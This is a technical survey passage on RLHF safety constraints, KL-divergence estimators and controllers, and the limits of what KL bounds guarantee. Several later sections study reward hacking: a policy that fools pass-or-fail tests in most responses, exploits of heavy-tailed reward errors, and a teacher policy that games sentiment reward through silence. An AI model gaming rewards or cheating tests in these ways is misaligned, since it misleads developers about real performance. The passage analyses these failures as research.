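Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, object that Lagrangian methods guarantee safety only on average over training, while developers cannot average the parameters of a large model. Their method, CS-RLHF, drops the learned multiplier and maximizes

E[r] − λ max(0, J)

with λ fixed. The penalty acts only when the average cost exceeds the limit, so the policy gains nothing by lowering the cost further.

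They prove that if rewards are at most R_max in size and λ is at least R_max/ε, the best policy for this objective exceeds the limit by no more than ε and earns at least as much reward as the best policy within the limit. The best policy within the limit incurs no penalty, so the best policy for the penalized objective must score at least as well after its penalty is subtracted. That penalty, λ max(0, J), therefore cannot exceed its advantage in reward over the best policy within the limit.

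If rewards can be negative, that advantage can be as large as 2R_max, so the argument requires λ to be at least 2R_max/ε. The stated value is enough if rewards are never negative. In practice, Pandit and colleagues choose λ by testing several values instead of using R_max.

This answers part of their own objection. The theorem concerns a single policy instead of an average over training, but it assumes that training finds the best policy. The safety limit still applies to the average response, as they acknowledge, so individual responses can be harmful.

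The same kind of penalty could in principle enforce a KL limit without a controller. In the normal example with a limit of 10 nats, the correct multiplier is 0.224, and any fixed weight above that on max(0, KL − 10) makes a KL of 10 nats optimal. An ordinary KL penalty with a β of 0.5 would instead hold the KL at 2 nats.

But the KL can still oscillate without the multiplier. If the policy takes gradient steps on its average reward with a step size of 0.01, a weight of 1 keeps the KL within about 0.2 nats of the limit. With a weight of 10, each crossing pushes the KL back to about 8.2 nats, and the policy needs more than 40 steps to return to the limit. The developer still has to choose a weight high enough to hold the limit but low enough to avoid large jumps.

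Pandit and colleagues apply the rectified penalty only to harm. In human comparisons on 1,172 prompts, their method, CS-RLHF, had a win rate of 59.5% against Safe RLHF for harmlessness and 54.4% for helpfulness, counting ties as half a win. On 120 unseen jailbreak prompts, written to trick a model into harmful answers, CS-RLHF gave 106 safe responses and Safe RLHF gave 22. CS-RLHF also has a new cost model, trained directly on safe and unsafe labels, so these results do not show how much the fixed penalty contributed.

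### Optimistic updates

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* keeps the learned multiplier but aims to stop the oscillation. Its method, OPD, first predicts a provisional policy and multiplier using values from the previous round, then uses these predictions to make the actual updates.

In the language model experiments, the prediction changes only the multiplier update. If g_t is the current gradient for log λ, OPD uses

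2g_t − g_{t−1} = g_t + (g_t − g_{t−1})

This is proportional-integral control of log λ with equal gains, which compensates for about one update of delay. If the policy takes many updates to respond, the extra damping will be small.

The convergence proof covers the last policy in a run instead of the average. Under its assumptions, the distance from the best policy and multiplier shrinks by at least a constant factor at each update. The main assumptions are:

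- some policy satisfies every constraint with room to spare;
- all rewards are bounded;
- the reference model gives every response at least some minimum probability;
- training can choose any distribution over responses and computes each update exactly.

Neural networks do not meet the last condition. A second result allows errors in the policy updates, but it requires that log-probabilities change smoothly with the parameters and that some policy in the network's class satisfy the constraints by a margin. It shows only that training approaches a region around the best policy. The region's size depends on the update errors and the minimum probability of a response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^940 possible 200-token responses, so that minimum cannot exceed about 10^−940. The guarantee may therefore be of little use for a real model, even if the assumptions formally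 hold.

In a toy problem, the policy chooses between two actions, and the constraint allows it to choose the more rewarding one at most 30% of the time. Standard dual ascent oscillates without settling, while OPD converges as intended.

The order of the updates matters here, however. With the paper's step sizes and a natural-gradient policy step, small errors grow by about 2.3% per update if the policy and multiplier updates both use old values. If the multiplier update uses the new policy instead, as in the paper's general description of such methods, the errors shrink by about 1.5% per update. The toy problem may therefore exaggerate the need for optimism.

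The language model test started from Alpaca-7B and used the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. OPD satisfied the safety constraint with competitive reward, while standard dual ascent made the model less safe. The step sizes were deliberately aggressive, with a policy learning rate about five times Safe RLHF's and a multiplier step size of 0.5, which is 12 to 50 times Safe RLHF's. This is evidence that OPD is less sensitive to poor settings, but it doesn't show that standard dual ascent fails at ordinary ones.

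### What happens to drift

In most of these methods, KL is a cost with a fixed price:

| Method | Constrained quantity | Treatment of KL |
|---|---|---|
| μ-PPO and ξ-PPO | Rewards | Objective to minimize |
| Safe RLHF | Average harm | Fixed coefficient |
| CS-RLHF | Average harm, with a fixed penalty | Fixed coefficient |
| OPD | Average harm | Fixed coefficient |

The OPD theorem does not cover a limit on drift, because all its constraints are on average scores. The KL term stays in the objective, where its fixed coefficient provides the curvature the proof requires.

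Reducing the share of harmful responses from 53.08% to 2.45% requires a KL divergence of at least 0.64 nats, and that minimum would be enough if every prompt had the same mix of harmful and harmless responses. The harm constraint does not prevent the policy from drifting much further to gain reward.

The learned multiplier can also change the drift while β stays fixed. Suppose the reward and the cost are independent under the reference model, and both follow a normal distribution with variance 1. With a KL coefficient of 0.224, the best policies have the following KLs:

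| λ | Maximizing r − λc | Maximizing (r − λc)/(1 + λ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 nats | 10 nats |
| 1 | 20 nats | 5 nats |
| 2 | 50 nats | 5.6 nats |
| 4 | 170 nats | 6.8 nats |

Without the division by 1 + λ, the policy drifts too far when the harm multiplier overshoots. The normalization in Safe RLHF keeps the KL within a factor of two in this example, but Safe RLHF's KL coefficient of 0.05 is much lower and would allow between 100 and 200 nats if training reached the optimum.

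Safe RLHF also uses the policy from each round as the reference model for the next. Three rounds that each move the policy 10 nats in the same direction would leave it 90 nats from the original model. A supervised loss on the original example responses also limits drift, but its weight fell from 8 in the first round to 1 in the third.

A developer could limit both harm and drift by using a KL controller alongside the harm multiplier, but the two would interact. If λ rises from 1 to 4 in the unnormalized example, β must rise by a factor of 2.9 to keep the KL at 10 nats. With Safe RLHF's update and a cost that stays 1 above the limit, λ rises from 1 to 4 in about 20 updates. OpenAI's controller would need about 54 updates to raise β by the required factor.

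## How the KL is measured and what errors do to the controller

A KL controller acts on an estimate of the KL, because a language model can write too many different responses for training code to compute the exact value. The code instead samples responses and averages a formula over them. Training often uses the same formula as the penalty that keeps the policy close to the reference model, but a formula that estimates the KL well can work badly as a penalty, and vice versa.

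### Three estimators

For a response y that the policy wrote, let L = log π(y|x) − log π_ref(y|x). Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, compare the three usual estimators:

- k1 = L
- k2 = L²/2
- k3 = L + exp(−L) − 1

k3 is k1 plus exp(−L) − 1. Because exp(−L) is π_ref/π, which averages 1 over the policy's own responses, the added term averages zero. k1 and k3 therefore both equal the KL on average, whereas k2 is biased. Only k1 can be negative on a single sample.

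Suppose the reference model answers A or B with equal probability. The table shows each estimator for two policies, one that answers A 60% of the time (a KL of 0.0201 nats) and one that answers A 90% of the time (0.368 nats). The standard deviation is for a single response.

| Policy | Estimator | Value for A | Value for B | Average | Bias | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% A | k1 | 0.182 | −0.223 | 0.0201 | 0 | 0.199 |
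| 60% A | k2 | 0.0166 | 0.0249 | 0.0199 | −0.0002 | 0.0041 |
| 60% A | k3 | 0.0157 | 0.0269 | 0.0201 | 0 | 0.0055 |
| 90% A | k1 | 0.588 | −1.609 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.659 |
| 90% A | k2 | 0.173 | 1.295 | 0.285 | −0.083 | 0.337 |
| 90% A | k3 | 0.143 | 2.391 | 0.368 | 0 | 0.674 |

When the policy is close to the reference model, k3 is 36 times less noisy than k1. It loses this advantage further away because it takes a large value on the rare answer B.

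Rare values matter much more when the code applies k3 to whole responses. In the normal example at 10 nats, exp(−L) averages 1 only because of responses that the policy writes about four times in a million. An ordinary batch contains none of them, so the k3 estimate is about 9 nats, and a controller with a target of 10 would hold the KL near 11. Applying k3 to each token and summing the results avoids most of this error, because the ratios for single tokens are usually closer to 1.

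In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) measured the problem on a GPT-2 model fine-tuned to write positive film reviews. With one response for each of 512 prompts, k1 gave 6.76 ± 0.16 nats and whole-response k3 gave 6.28 ± 2.54. They attribute k3's lower average to numerical instability, though missing rare responses would also lower it. The spread of k1 is almost exactly what the normal example predicts for 512 responses.

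Their own estimator replaces the log ratio of each sampled token with the exact KL between the two models' next-token distributions at that position. It is never negative, and its spread of 0.11 nats implies about half the variance of k1, the same reduction as doubling the batch. They trained 18 models with this estimator's gradient and 18 with the standard one, at various values of β. Of the models with the best trade-offs between reward and KL, 76% were trained with the new estimator's gradient.

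### A negative reading

With the 60% policy, a batch of five As and five Bs has an average k1 of −0.02 nats. About 37% of ten-response batches have a negative average, compared with fewer than one in a thousand batches of 1,024 responses.

Suppose the true KL equals the target of 0.0201 nats. A reading of −0.02 nats gives a relative error of about −2, which OpenAI's 2019 rule clips to −0.2, so β falls by 2%. A batch with seven As gives a reading of 0.061 nats, which raises β by 2%. The effects of high and low readings nearly cancel, so β fluctuates without a strong trend.

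The noise does more damage to the controller's sensitivity. Only a batch with exactly six As gives an unclipped error, so the rule responds mostly to how often readings are high or low, and hardly to their size. If the true KL rises to 20% above the target, the average clipped error rises by about 0.01, compared with 0.2 for a noiseless reading. Small batches therefore cut the effective gain by a factor of about 20.

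### When the penalty has the wrong gradient

The controller can tolerate errors in the measured KL. A constant bias shifts the KL at which the policy settles, and noise makes β fluctuate. An error in the gradient of the KL penalty is more serious, because the controller relies on a higher β lowering the KL, and with a wrong gradient that may not happen.

Changing the policy changes both the log ratio of each response and how often that response is sampled, and the true gradient of the KL includes both effects. If the code puts an estimator in the loss, automatic differentiation accounts only for the change in the estimator's value, whereas subtracting the estimator from the reward as a fixed number accounts only for the change in how often each response is sampled.

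For the policy that answers A 90% of the time, the true gradient with respect to the log odds of A is 0.198. The estimators give:

| Estimator | In the loss | In the reward |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | 0 | 0.198 |
| k2 | 0.198 | −0.101 |
| k3 | 0.400 | −0.202 |

The penalty moves the policy back towards the reference model when the number is positive and further away when it is negative.

When k1 is in the loss, its gradient is that of log π, since the reference model is frozen. This gradient always averages to zero because probabilities sum to one. In this example, A contributes 0.9 × 0.1 and B contributes −0.1 × 0.9. When k3 is in the reward, it subtracts 2.39 for B and only 0.14 for A, so it penalizes the policy more for the answer it has almost stopped giving.

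With k1 in the loss, β has no average effect on the KL. If the KL stays well above the target, OpenAI's rule raises β by 2% per update. After 350 updates, β is a thousand times larger, and the random part of the penalty's gradient has grown with it. With k3 in the reward, the feedback has the wrong sign, because more drift raises β and a higher β causes more drift.

OpenAI's 2019 code avoids both failures because it subtracts k1 from the reward. GRPO puts k3 in the loss, which restrains the policy through KL(π_ref ‖ π) rather than KL(π ‖ π_ref). A controller could still hold KL(π ‖ π_ref) at its target, but the policy would generally not have the highest reward available at that KL, and β would not be the Lagrange multiplier on the KL limit.

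*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) also derives these gradients for the three estimators when they are used in the loss. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) describes a remedy in the training library verl that combines the value of k3 with the gradient of k2. As long as the responses come from the current policy, this gives the controller an unbiased estimate of the KL and the policy the correct KL gradient.

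Tang and Munos tested the gradients on a policy that had 100 possible answers and started away from its reference. Differentiating k1 let the KL rise, and differentiating k3 lowered it more slowly than the correct gradient. When they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics with β at 0.001, k3 in the loss and the correct gradient gave similar rewards at each KL. This result fits the two-answer example, where the two gradients are 0.100 and 0.097 for the 60% policy.

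When they trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one that it initially differed from greatly, the correct token-level gradient steadily lowered the KL, while training with k3 made little progress. A token-level loss ignores how each token affects the KL of later tokens, and including that effect lowered the KL even faster.

### Where to put the estimator

Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues tested k1 and k3 in both positions in *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics, generating fresh responses for each update and fixing β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 or 1.

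| Estimator | Position | Result |
|---|---|---|
| k1 | Reward | Stable |
| k1 | Loss | Unstable at some values of β |
| k3 | Reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β |
| k3 | Loss | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was unstable at 1 and stable at 0.05, and the paper describes its run at 0.1 as stable in one place and unstable in another. The stable runs performed about as well as training without a penalty, which is expected because the k1 term's gradient averages zero. Shah and colleagues suggest that the term's noise causes the instability. But noise should do more harm at higher β, so Llama's instability at 0.05 but not at 0.1 suggests that chance also affected the results.

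Of the two stable settings, k1 in the reward gave better models than k3 in the loss. At a β of 0.05, Qwen's relative gains were 6.2% on mathematics and 19.1% on college science questions. Llama's were 15.9% and 3.7%.

It is less clear that the correct gradient caused these gains. The two versions drift by different amounts at the same β, and in the two-answer example the gradient from k3 in the loss is twice as large as it should be. Lower values of β also gave better results in both settings, so k3 may have done worse partly because its penalty was stronger. Using a controller to hold both versions at the same measured KL would separate the two explanations.

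Putting an estimator in both the reward and the loss restores the correct gradient, because each placement supplies the part the other lacks. Shah and colleagues tried this with k1 and k3 on Qwen at a β of 0.1, and both versions performed better than k3 in the loss alone. However, training without a penalty did best on a task that involved predicting the inputs and outputs of code.

### Responses from an older policy

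When k1 is used in the loss, its expected gradient is zero only if the responses come from the current policy. After the first gradient step on a batch, the responses come from a slightly older policy. Lowering k1 then makes those responses less likely, which drives the current policy away from the older one. This could explain a collapse reported in *Principled RL for Diffusion LLMs Emerges from a Sequence-Level Perspective* (2025), which studies models that fill in text in parallel instead of left to right. With k1, the policy improved at first, but then the KL estimate fell far below zero, the gradient grew out of control and performance collapsed. Training stayed stable with k2.

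Old responses also make the KL estimate wrong. Suppose the policy answered A 85% of the time when it wrote a batch and now does so 90% of the time. Its true KL is now 0.37 nats, but on that batch k1 averages 0.26 and k3 averages 0.48. Even if the true KL were exactly on target, OpenAI's rule would lower β by 2% with k1 and raise it by 2% with k3. According to PyTorch's documentation page *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, k3 estimates neither direction of the KL when the tokens come from another source.

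The standard correction multiplies each value by the ratio w = π/π_old, where π_old is the policy that generated the response. In the example, the weights are 0.90/0.85 for A and 0.10/0.15 for B, and both estimators then average 0.37. In *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that GRPO omits this weight from its KL term, so its gradient does not match the objective it is meant to optimize. They correct the term to w × k3 for each token and derive matching losses for both directions of the KL.

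They trained Qwen3-4B with four versions of their method. After 400 steps, the models scored between 47% and 53% on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, compared with 34% for GRPO and 45% for DAPO, a later variant of GRPO. The method also changes the clipping and periodically replaces the reference model, so these scores do not show how much of the improvement came from adding the missing weight.

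Correcting the KL of a whole response is harder because the response's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If each token's log weight varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.02, a batch of 1,024 responses with 4,096 tokens each is about as informative as 200 unweighted responses. At 0.05, the batch is less informative than a single unweighted response. For long responses, a developer may do better to measure the older policy's KL accurately and accept the delay.

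### Summed or averaged over tokens

When the target is set for the KL summed over a response, longer responses lower the KL permitted per token. If the target is 50 nats and training lengthens the responses from 1,000 tokens to 4,000, the permitted average falls from 0.05 nats per token to 0.0125. The controller would raise β even if the policy's KL per token had not changed, and the policy could lower its summed KL just by producing shorter responses.

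With an average target of 0.05 nats per token, the permitted total grows from 50 to 200 nats as a response lengthens from 1,000 to 4,000 tokens. The policy can also halve the average KL of a 1,000-token response by adding 1,000 tokens where its next-token distribution matches the reference model's, and the controller would then lower β.

Li, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Signal Reshaping for GRPO in Weak-Feedback Agentic Code Repair*, compared sums and averages while training a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model to fix C++ compilation errors. The penalty pulled the policy towards the same model given a hint about the correct repair, so this KL did not measure drift from a frozen reference model, but length affects it in the same way.

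| KL penalty | β | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average, in the reward | 0.25 | Almost the same as no penalty |
| Average, in the reward | 50 | Learning suppressed, with a later fall in reward |
| Sum, in the reward | 0.25 | Clearly unstable, stopped early |
| Sum, in the reward | 0.05 | Unstable, but slightly milder |
| Sum, in the reward | 0.02 | Long run, but no gain in accuracy |
| Per token, in the advantage | 1 | Rapid growth in the gradient, then divergence |

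For a 10,000-token response, a β of 50 on the average per-token KL is equivalent to a β of 0.005 on the summed KL. The smallest coefficient on the sum was therefore about four times as strong as the largest one on the average.

A summed penalty can also make GRPO rank responses to the same prompt by length. In this study the reward for a repair was 0, 0.5 or 1. If two responses of 5,000 and 15,000 tokens both average 0.01 nats per token, their KLs are 50 and 150 nats. At a β of 0.02, their penalties are 1 and 3, which differ by twice the largest possible difference in reward.

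In the long training run at 0.02, the gradient norm reached about 100, compared with about 0.1 without the penalty, and the policy's entropy fell almost to zero. The model repaired about 36% of the test cases, compared with 48% without the penalty. Averaging did not improve accuracy either, so length cannot be the only problem. Li and colleagues also attribute the poor results to the penalty being spread over many tokens that have little to do with whether a repair succeeds.

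### Delay, mismatched software and smoothing

Large training runs often sample asynchronously, with some machines writing responses while others update the policy. A KL measured on those responses may describe a policy from several updates ago. In the two-variable loop model, if the policy responds slowly and the KL measurement is D updates late, oscillations die out only when the gain is below about 1/(2(D + 1)). With OpenAI's gain of 0.1, they die out for delays of up to about four updates. A delay of 10 updates requires a gain below 0.045, and a delay of 20 requires one below 0.024.

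Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B asynchronously at levels of 5, 10 and 20, roughly the number of updates by which sampling can lag. With β fixed at 0.005, k1 in the reward and k3 in the loss kept training stable, while runs without a penalty became unstable. The penalty was therefore most useful under the delays that make an adaptive coefficient hardest to control.

Sampling and training also often run on different software, which can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Li and colleagues measured a gap of around 0.01 in log-probability. If the code takes the policy's probabilities from one program and the reference model's from the other, the KL estimate includes this gap. Over a 1,000-token response, a gap of 0.01 that always had the same sign would shift the estimate by 10 nats. If the sign varied at random, the error would typically be about 0.3 nats. Computing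 both sets of probabilities with the training software avoids most of this error. The gap was similar in Li and colleagues' stable and unstable runs, so it probably did not cause the instabilities.

Smoothing the KL adds delay. A moving average that gives its previous value a weight of 0.8 cuts independent noise to a third but lags by four updates, the longest delay allowed at OpenAI's gain. The weight of 0.9 in the Pixelis example cuts the noise to 23% but makes the swings in the loop model grow.

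OpenAI's rule gains little from smoothing when batches are large. A sampling error of 1.4% changes β by only 0.14%, and the rule already averages out noise by adding up many errors. Smoothing is more useful for a controller with a proportional or derivative term, or when batches are so small that most readings hit the clip. A larger batch would help in those cases too, without the lag that smoothing adds.

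Zhang and colleagues instead use a smoothed KL to decide when to reset the reference model. Their method can replace it with the current policy whenever a moving average of the token-level KL passes a target. Like the resets in Kimi's training, this returns the measured KL to zero but does not limit the total drift.

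## What a limit on KL guarantees about a model's behaviour

Even if a controller always keeps the KL of whole responses at or below 10 nats, and the developer measures it without error, the limit restricts changes in the model's behaviour much more loosely than one might hope.

### From nats to probabilities

Take any behaviour that a response either shows or does not show, such as insulting the user. Let q be the share of the reference model's responses that show it, and p the share of the policy's. The KL splits into three parts:

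KL(π ‖ π_ref) = k(p, q) + p KL₁ + (1 − p) KL₀

where k(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

KL₁ compares the two models on responses that show the behaviour, and KL₀ compares them on the rest. Neither can be negative, so k(p, q) is never larger than the full KL. Sorting responses into categories cannot increase the KL between two models, which is a case of the data-processing inequality. Under a limit of d nats, p can rise only until k(p, q) reaches d.

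If the policy always shows the behaviour, k(p, q) is log(1/q), so the reference model must show it at least once in e^d responses. If the policy shows it half the time, k(p, q) is about ½ log(1/(4q)), so the reference model needs to show it only about once in 4e^(2d) responses. The table gives the lowest rate in the reference model that lets the policy reach each share.

| Share of the policy's responses | Frequency in the reference model, limit of 10 nats | Frequency in the reference model, limit of 12 nats |
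|---|---|---|
| All | 1 in 22,000 | 1 in 163,000 |
| Half | 1 in 1.9 billion | 1 in 106 billion |
| A tenth | about 1 in 10^45 | about 1 in 10^54 |
| A hundredth | about 1 in 10^437 | about 1 in 10^524 |

Each extra nat multiplies the figure in the top row by 2.7, so an overshoot from 10 to 12 nats multiplies it by seven. At 22.1 nats, the peak of the simulated overshoot, a behaviour that the reference model shows once in 4 billion responses could become certain.

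The lower rows are more worrying. A rate of 1% is high for a seriously harmful behaviour, and a limit of 10 nats hardly constrains how often such a behaviour occurs. To guarantee that a one-in-a-million behaviour stays below 1%, the developer would need a limit of about 0.08 nats.

Policies can reach these bounds. A policy that keeps only the original's responses with the behaviour has a KL of exactly log(1/q), like the earlier policy that kept only passing responses. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) proves that no other policy that always shows the behaviour is closer to the original. It also proves that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the closest policy that always passes.

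Using the bound also requires knowing q. If a developer samples 66,000 responses and never sees the behaviour, they can be 95% confident that q is below 1 in 22,000. Under a 10-nat limit, that is enough to rule out the behaviour becoming certain, but ruling out a rise to a probability of one half would take nearly 6 billion samples.

### Averages over prompts

Controllers usually limit the mean KL over prompts. The bound still holds if p and q are averaged over the same prompts, but it does not apply to each prompt separately. A mean of 10 nats allows a tenth of the prompts to have a KL of 100 nats if the rest have zero. On that tenth, the policy could always give a response that the reference model would give once in 10^43 samples. The same mean allows a hundredth of the prompts to have a KL of 1,000 nats, which is enough for the policy to always output a fixed string of 90 tokens, even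 if the reference model gave each token only one chance in 50,000.

A single β can produce nearly this much inequality even when the controller works correctly, because it allows more drift on prompts whose rewards vary more. In the normal example, if the rewards have a standard deviation of 10 on a tenth of the prompts and 1 on the rest, a mean KL of 10 nats means about 92 nats on each prompt in the first group and 0.9 on each prompt in the second.

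A developer can at least find such extremes easily by logging the largest log ratios as well as the mean. In the normal example, the log ratio for one response at 100 nats has a standard deviation of about 14, so it would stand out clearly from responses near zero.

A limit on mean KL constrains the model only weakly on prompts that are rare in the training set, and not at all on prompts that are absent from it. If one kind of prompt makes up a thousandth of the training set, a mean of 10 nats over the whole set allows a mean KL of up to 10,000 nats on those prompts. The same weights produce all the answers, so answers to familiar and unfamiliar prompts usually change together, but only experiments can show how closely.

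### What KL predicts in practice

Forgetting is one such test, because it concerns skills the new training does not exercise. Shenfeld and colleagues trained a small network to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much worse it became at recognizing clothes. Some runs used reinforcement learning and others supervised training on various labels. A single quadratic function of the KL on the digit task predicted forgetting across all the runs, with the R² of 0.96 that Lambert cites.

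That figure uses KL(π_ref ‖ π). R² was 0.93 for the opposite direction, which controllers measure, still far above the 0.34 to 0.58 for measures of how much the weights had changed. R² fell to 0.71 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model learning mathematics, science questions and tool use, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute to noise in their estimates of KL and accuracy.

They also changed the KL directly by working out which correct labels for the digit task would keep the network closest to its original behaviour, and then using those labels for supervised training. This caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. The result supports the idea that closeness itself protects old skills, which a correlation alone could not establish.

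*Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a looser relationship, with a correlation of 0.52 between KL and the drop on other tasks across its models, methods and datasets. A straight line would therefore explain only about 27% of the variation, though some of the scatter may come from estimating each KL from just 100 examples. KL on the new task thus looks like a useful but imprecise warning sign for forgetting. The language models in *RL's Razor* were trained without a KL penalty, so its results do not show how much a controller would help.

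KL also predicts over-optimization, the point at which a higher score from the reward model stops meaning better responses. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* fits the gold score, its stand-in for human judgment, with simple curves. Writing s for the square root of the KL, the gold score is

s(a − b log s) for reinforcement learning

s(a − bs) for best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the original model and keeps the one that the proxy reward model scores highest. The first curve peaks at s = exp(a/b − 1) and the second at s = a/(2b). The best-of-n formula, fitted to data up to about 6 nats of KL, accurately predicted the scores up to about 10 nats.

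The constants a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data, so no single KL target suits every run. Policy size mattered little, as policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL. However, reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n for the same amount of optimization, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* advises against using KL to compare methods. It also notes that a small, well-targeted change can alter behaviour substantially at a low KL, which fits the probability bounds.

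Later work extends these findings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the reinforcement learning curve also fits methods such as DPO, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the KL limit should depend on the amount of preference data. In their model, the rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ. A policy that learns from M comparisons within a limit of K nats can improve the average reward by at most

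σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where p is the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Beyond roughly log(pM) nats, more drift cannot bring more real improvement, because the data cannot identify better responses. The useful limit therefore grows very slowly: 500 times as many comparisons justify only about 6 more nats.

Aouad and colleagues tested how the best gold score depends on the amount of data, M, using up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter reward model. For their smallest proxy, the score followed √(log M) with an R² of 0.992. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, at 0.990, while √M reached only 0.803. This is strong evidence that the score grows slowly with data, but weaker evidence for the exact form of that growth. The tests used best-of-n and reweighted samples, so the result is still a prediction for reinforcement learning.

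### When the reward is wrong

In theory, a KL limit also bounds how misleading the reward can become. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use a standard inequality for this. If h is the error in the reward, then for any positive number c,

E_π[h] ≤ (KL(π ‖ π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(ch)])/c

E_ref is an average over the reference model's responses. If the errors in those responses follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation s, the best choice of c shows that the fine-tuned model's average error is at most s√(2 KL). A limit of 10 nats therefore keeps the average error at or below 4.47s.

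With heavy-tailed errors, however, the average of exp(ch) is infinite, so the bound gives no limit. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that a policy can then earn an arbitrarily high average reward with an arbitrarily small KL, while being no more useful than the reference model. It does this by occasionally producing responses whose rewards are far too high. If a policy produces such responses with probability α, and the reference model with a much smaller probability q, the KL is only about α log(α/q).

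Suppose the reference model's chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. A policy can raise its average reward by about 10 by exceeding a reward of 1,000 in one response out of a hundred, which requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats from the reference model. It can get the same increase by exceeding a million in one response out of 100,000, which requires only 0.0003 nats. If rewards were normally distributed with variance 1, an increase of 10 would require 50 nats.

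A target-KL controller does not solve this problem. Kwa and colleagues argue that once the reward is high, a policy at a fixed KL gains more from making its rare exploits more extreme than from improving its ordinary responses. They expect the policy to end up about as useful as the reference model, though this part of their argument relies on an informal toy model.

The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested did not seem to have heavy tails. Rewards for text from a Llama model looked roughly normal, and a search for high-scoring token sequences found nothing worth exploiting. Using the best sequence in 1% of responses would have required a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raised the average reward by only 0.026. Even with light tails, their guarantee of good outcomes also requires the errors to be independent of true quality, and they doubt that this holds in practice.

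A bounded reward, such as a pass-or-fail test, can't have heavy tails, but it can still reward cheating. Suppose the reference model solves a hard programming task honestly once in a million attempts and fools the test once in 22,000. The policy that always passes with the smallest KL from the reference model keeps the same ratio of cheating to honest solutions, so it cheats in 98% of its responses at a KL of just under 10 nats.

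### When the reference model is only an imitation

The reference model is an approximation, usually of people whose behaviour the developer trusts. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a model can be close to the reference model without being close to those people. If the people never do something that the reference model does once in a thousand responses, an exact copy of the reference model has zero KL from the reference model but infinite KL from the people.

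The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that gives some weight to every possible program for predicting human behaviour, and more weight to shorter ones. For any such program, there is another that predicts the same behaviour until some event that has never happened, and from then on predicts whatever earns the most reward. This second program is only slightly longer, and no past data can rule it out, so the imitator must give it some weight. A policy that follows it has a KL divergence from the imitator of at most 0.69 nats for each extra bit in the program. This bound does not depend on how long the policy acts after the event, and it rises extremely slowly with more training data.

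A KL limit of 10 nats allows a program of only 14 bits. But 820 nats, the KL of a 16,384-token response at 0.05 nats per token, allows one of nearly 1,200 bits. No real language model is an ideal imitator, so these figures show how the required KL grows with program length and should not serve as thresholds.

Cohen and colleagues also tested something close to a perfect controller. They built a policy whose architecture kept its total KL from Mixtral, a large language model, within a set budget in every conversation. The policy played a teacher and was rewarded when the student's replies sounded positive. It learned to send empty messages, because the student then often sent empty replies, which earned a safe, neutral score. With a budget of 20 nats, the policy could settle into mutual silence almost completely, and with 10 nats it could do so partly.

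In both cases, the policy spent most of its budget on the first few turns. Once the conversation had gone quiet, Mixtral itself predicted more silence, so continuing cost very little. Longer conversations with the same total budget therefore had at least as large a share of empty replies, although their average KL per token was lower. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total KL over a conversation. When GPT-3.5 compared transcripts, it preferred the original Mixtral to the 10-nat policy 85% of the time and to the 20-nat policy 89% of the time. (One of the four 10-nat runs earned much less reward, and the researchers left it out as insufficiently optimized.)

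One proposal is a more cautious reference model, which gives each action the lowest probability that any plausible model of the trusted people assigns to it. With high probability, a KL limit measured from this reference model is at least as strict as one measured from the people themselves. The probabilities can add up to less than one, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks a person for help. Nobody can yet compute this reference model at a useful scale, and someone must be available to answer the system's repeated requests for help.

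### Repairing the reward and constraining the behaviour

Even with a trustworthy reference model, a KL limit only restricts how strongly training optimizes the given reward. Wang and colleagues argue for changing the reward instead. Their method gives responses a bonus designed to reduce regret, which is how far the policy could fall short of the best alternative if the reward model is wrong. They trained a small Qwen model with several methods and scored the results with a separate reward model.

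| Method | Best held-out score | KL at that point (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| Protection against the worst-case reward | 0.79 | 33.3 |
| Protection against the worst-case regret | 1.43 | 32.5 |

The last two methods drifted almost equally far, yet one improved the held-out score by nearly twice as much as the other. The KL alone is therefore weak evidence of whether the drift was worthwhile. Limiting drift can also be combined with correcting for the reward model's errors. Wang and colleagues use the measured KL to decide how much to distrust the reward model, since its errors tend to grow with drift.

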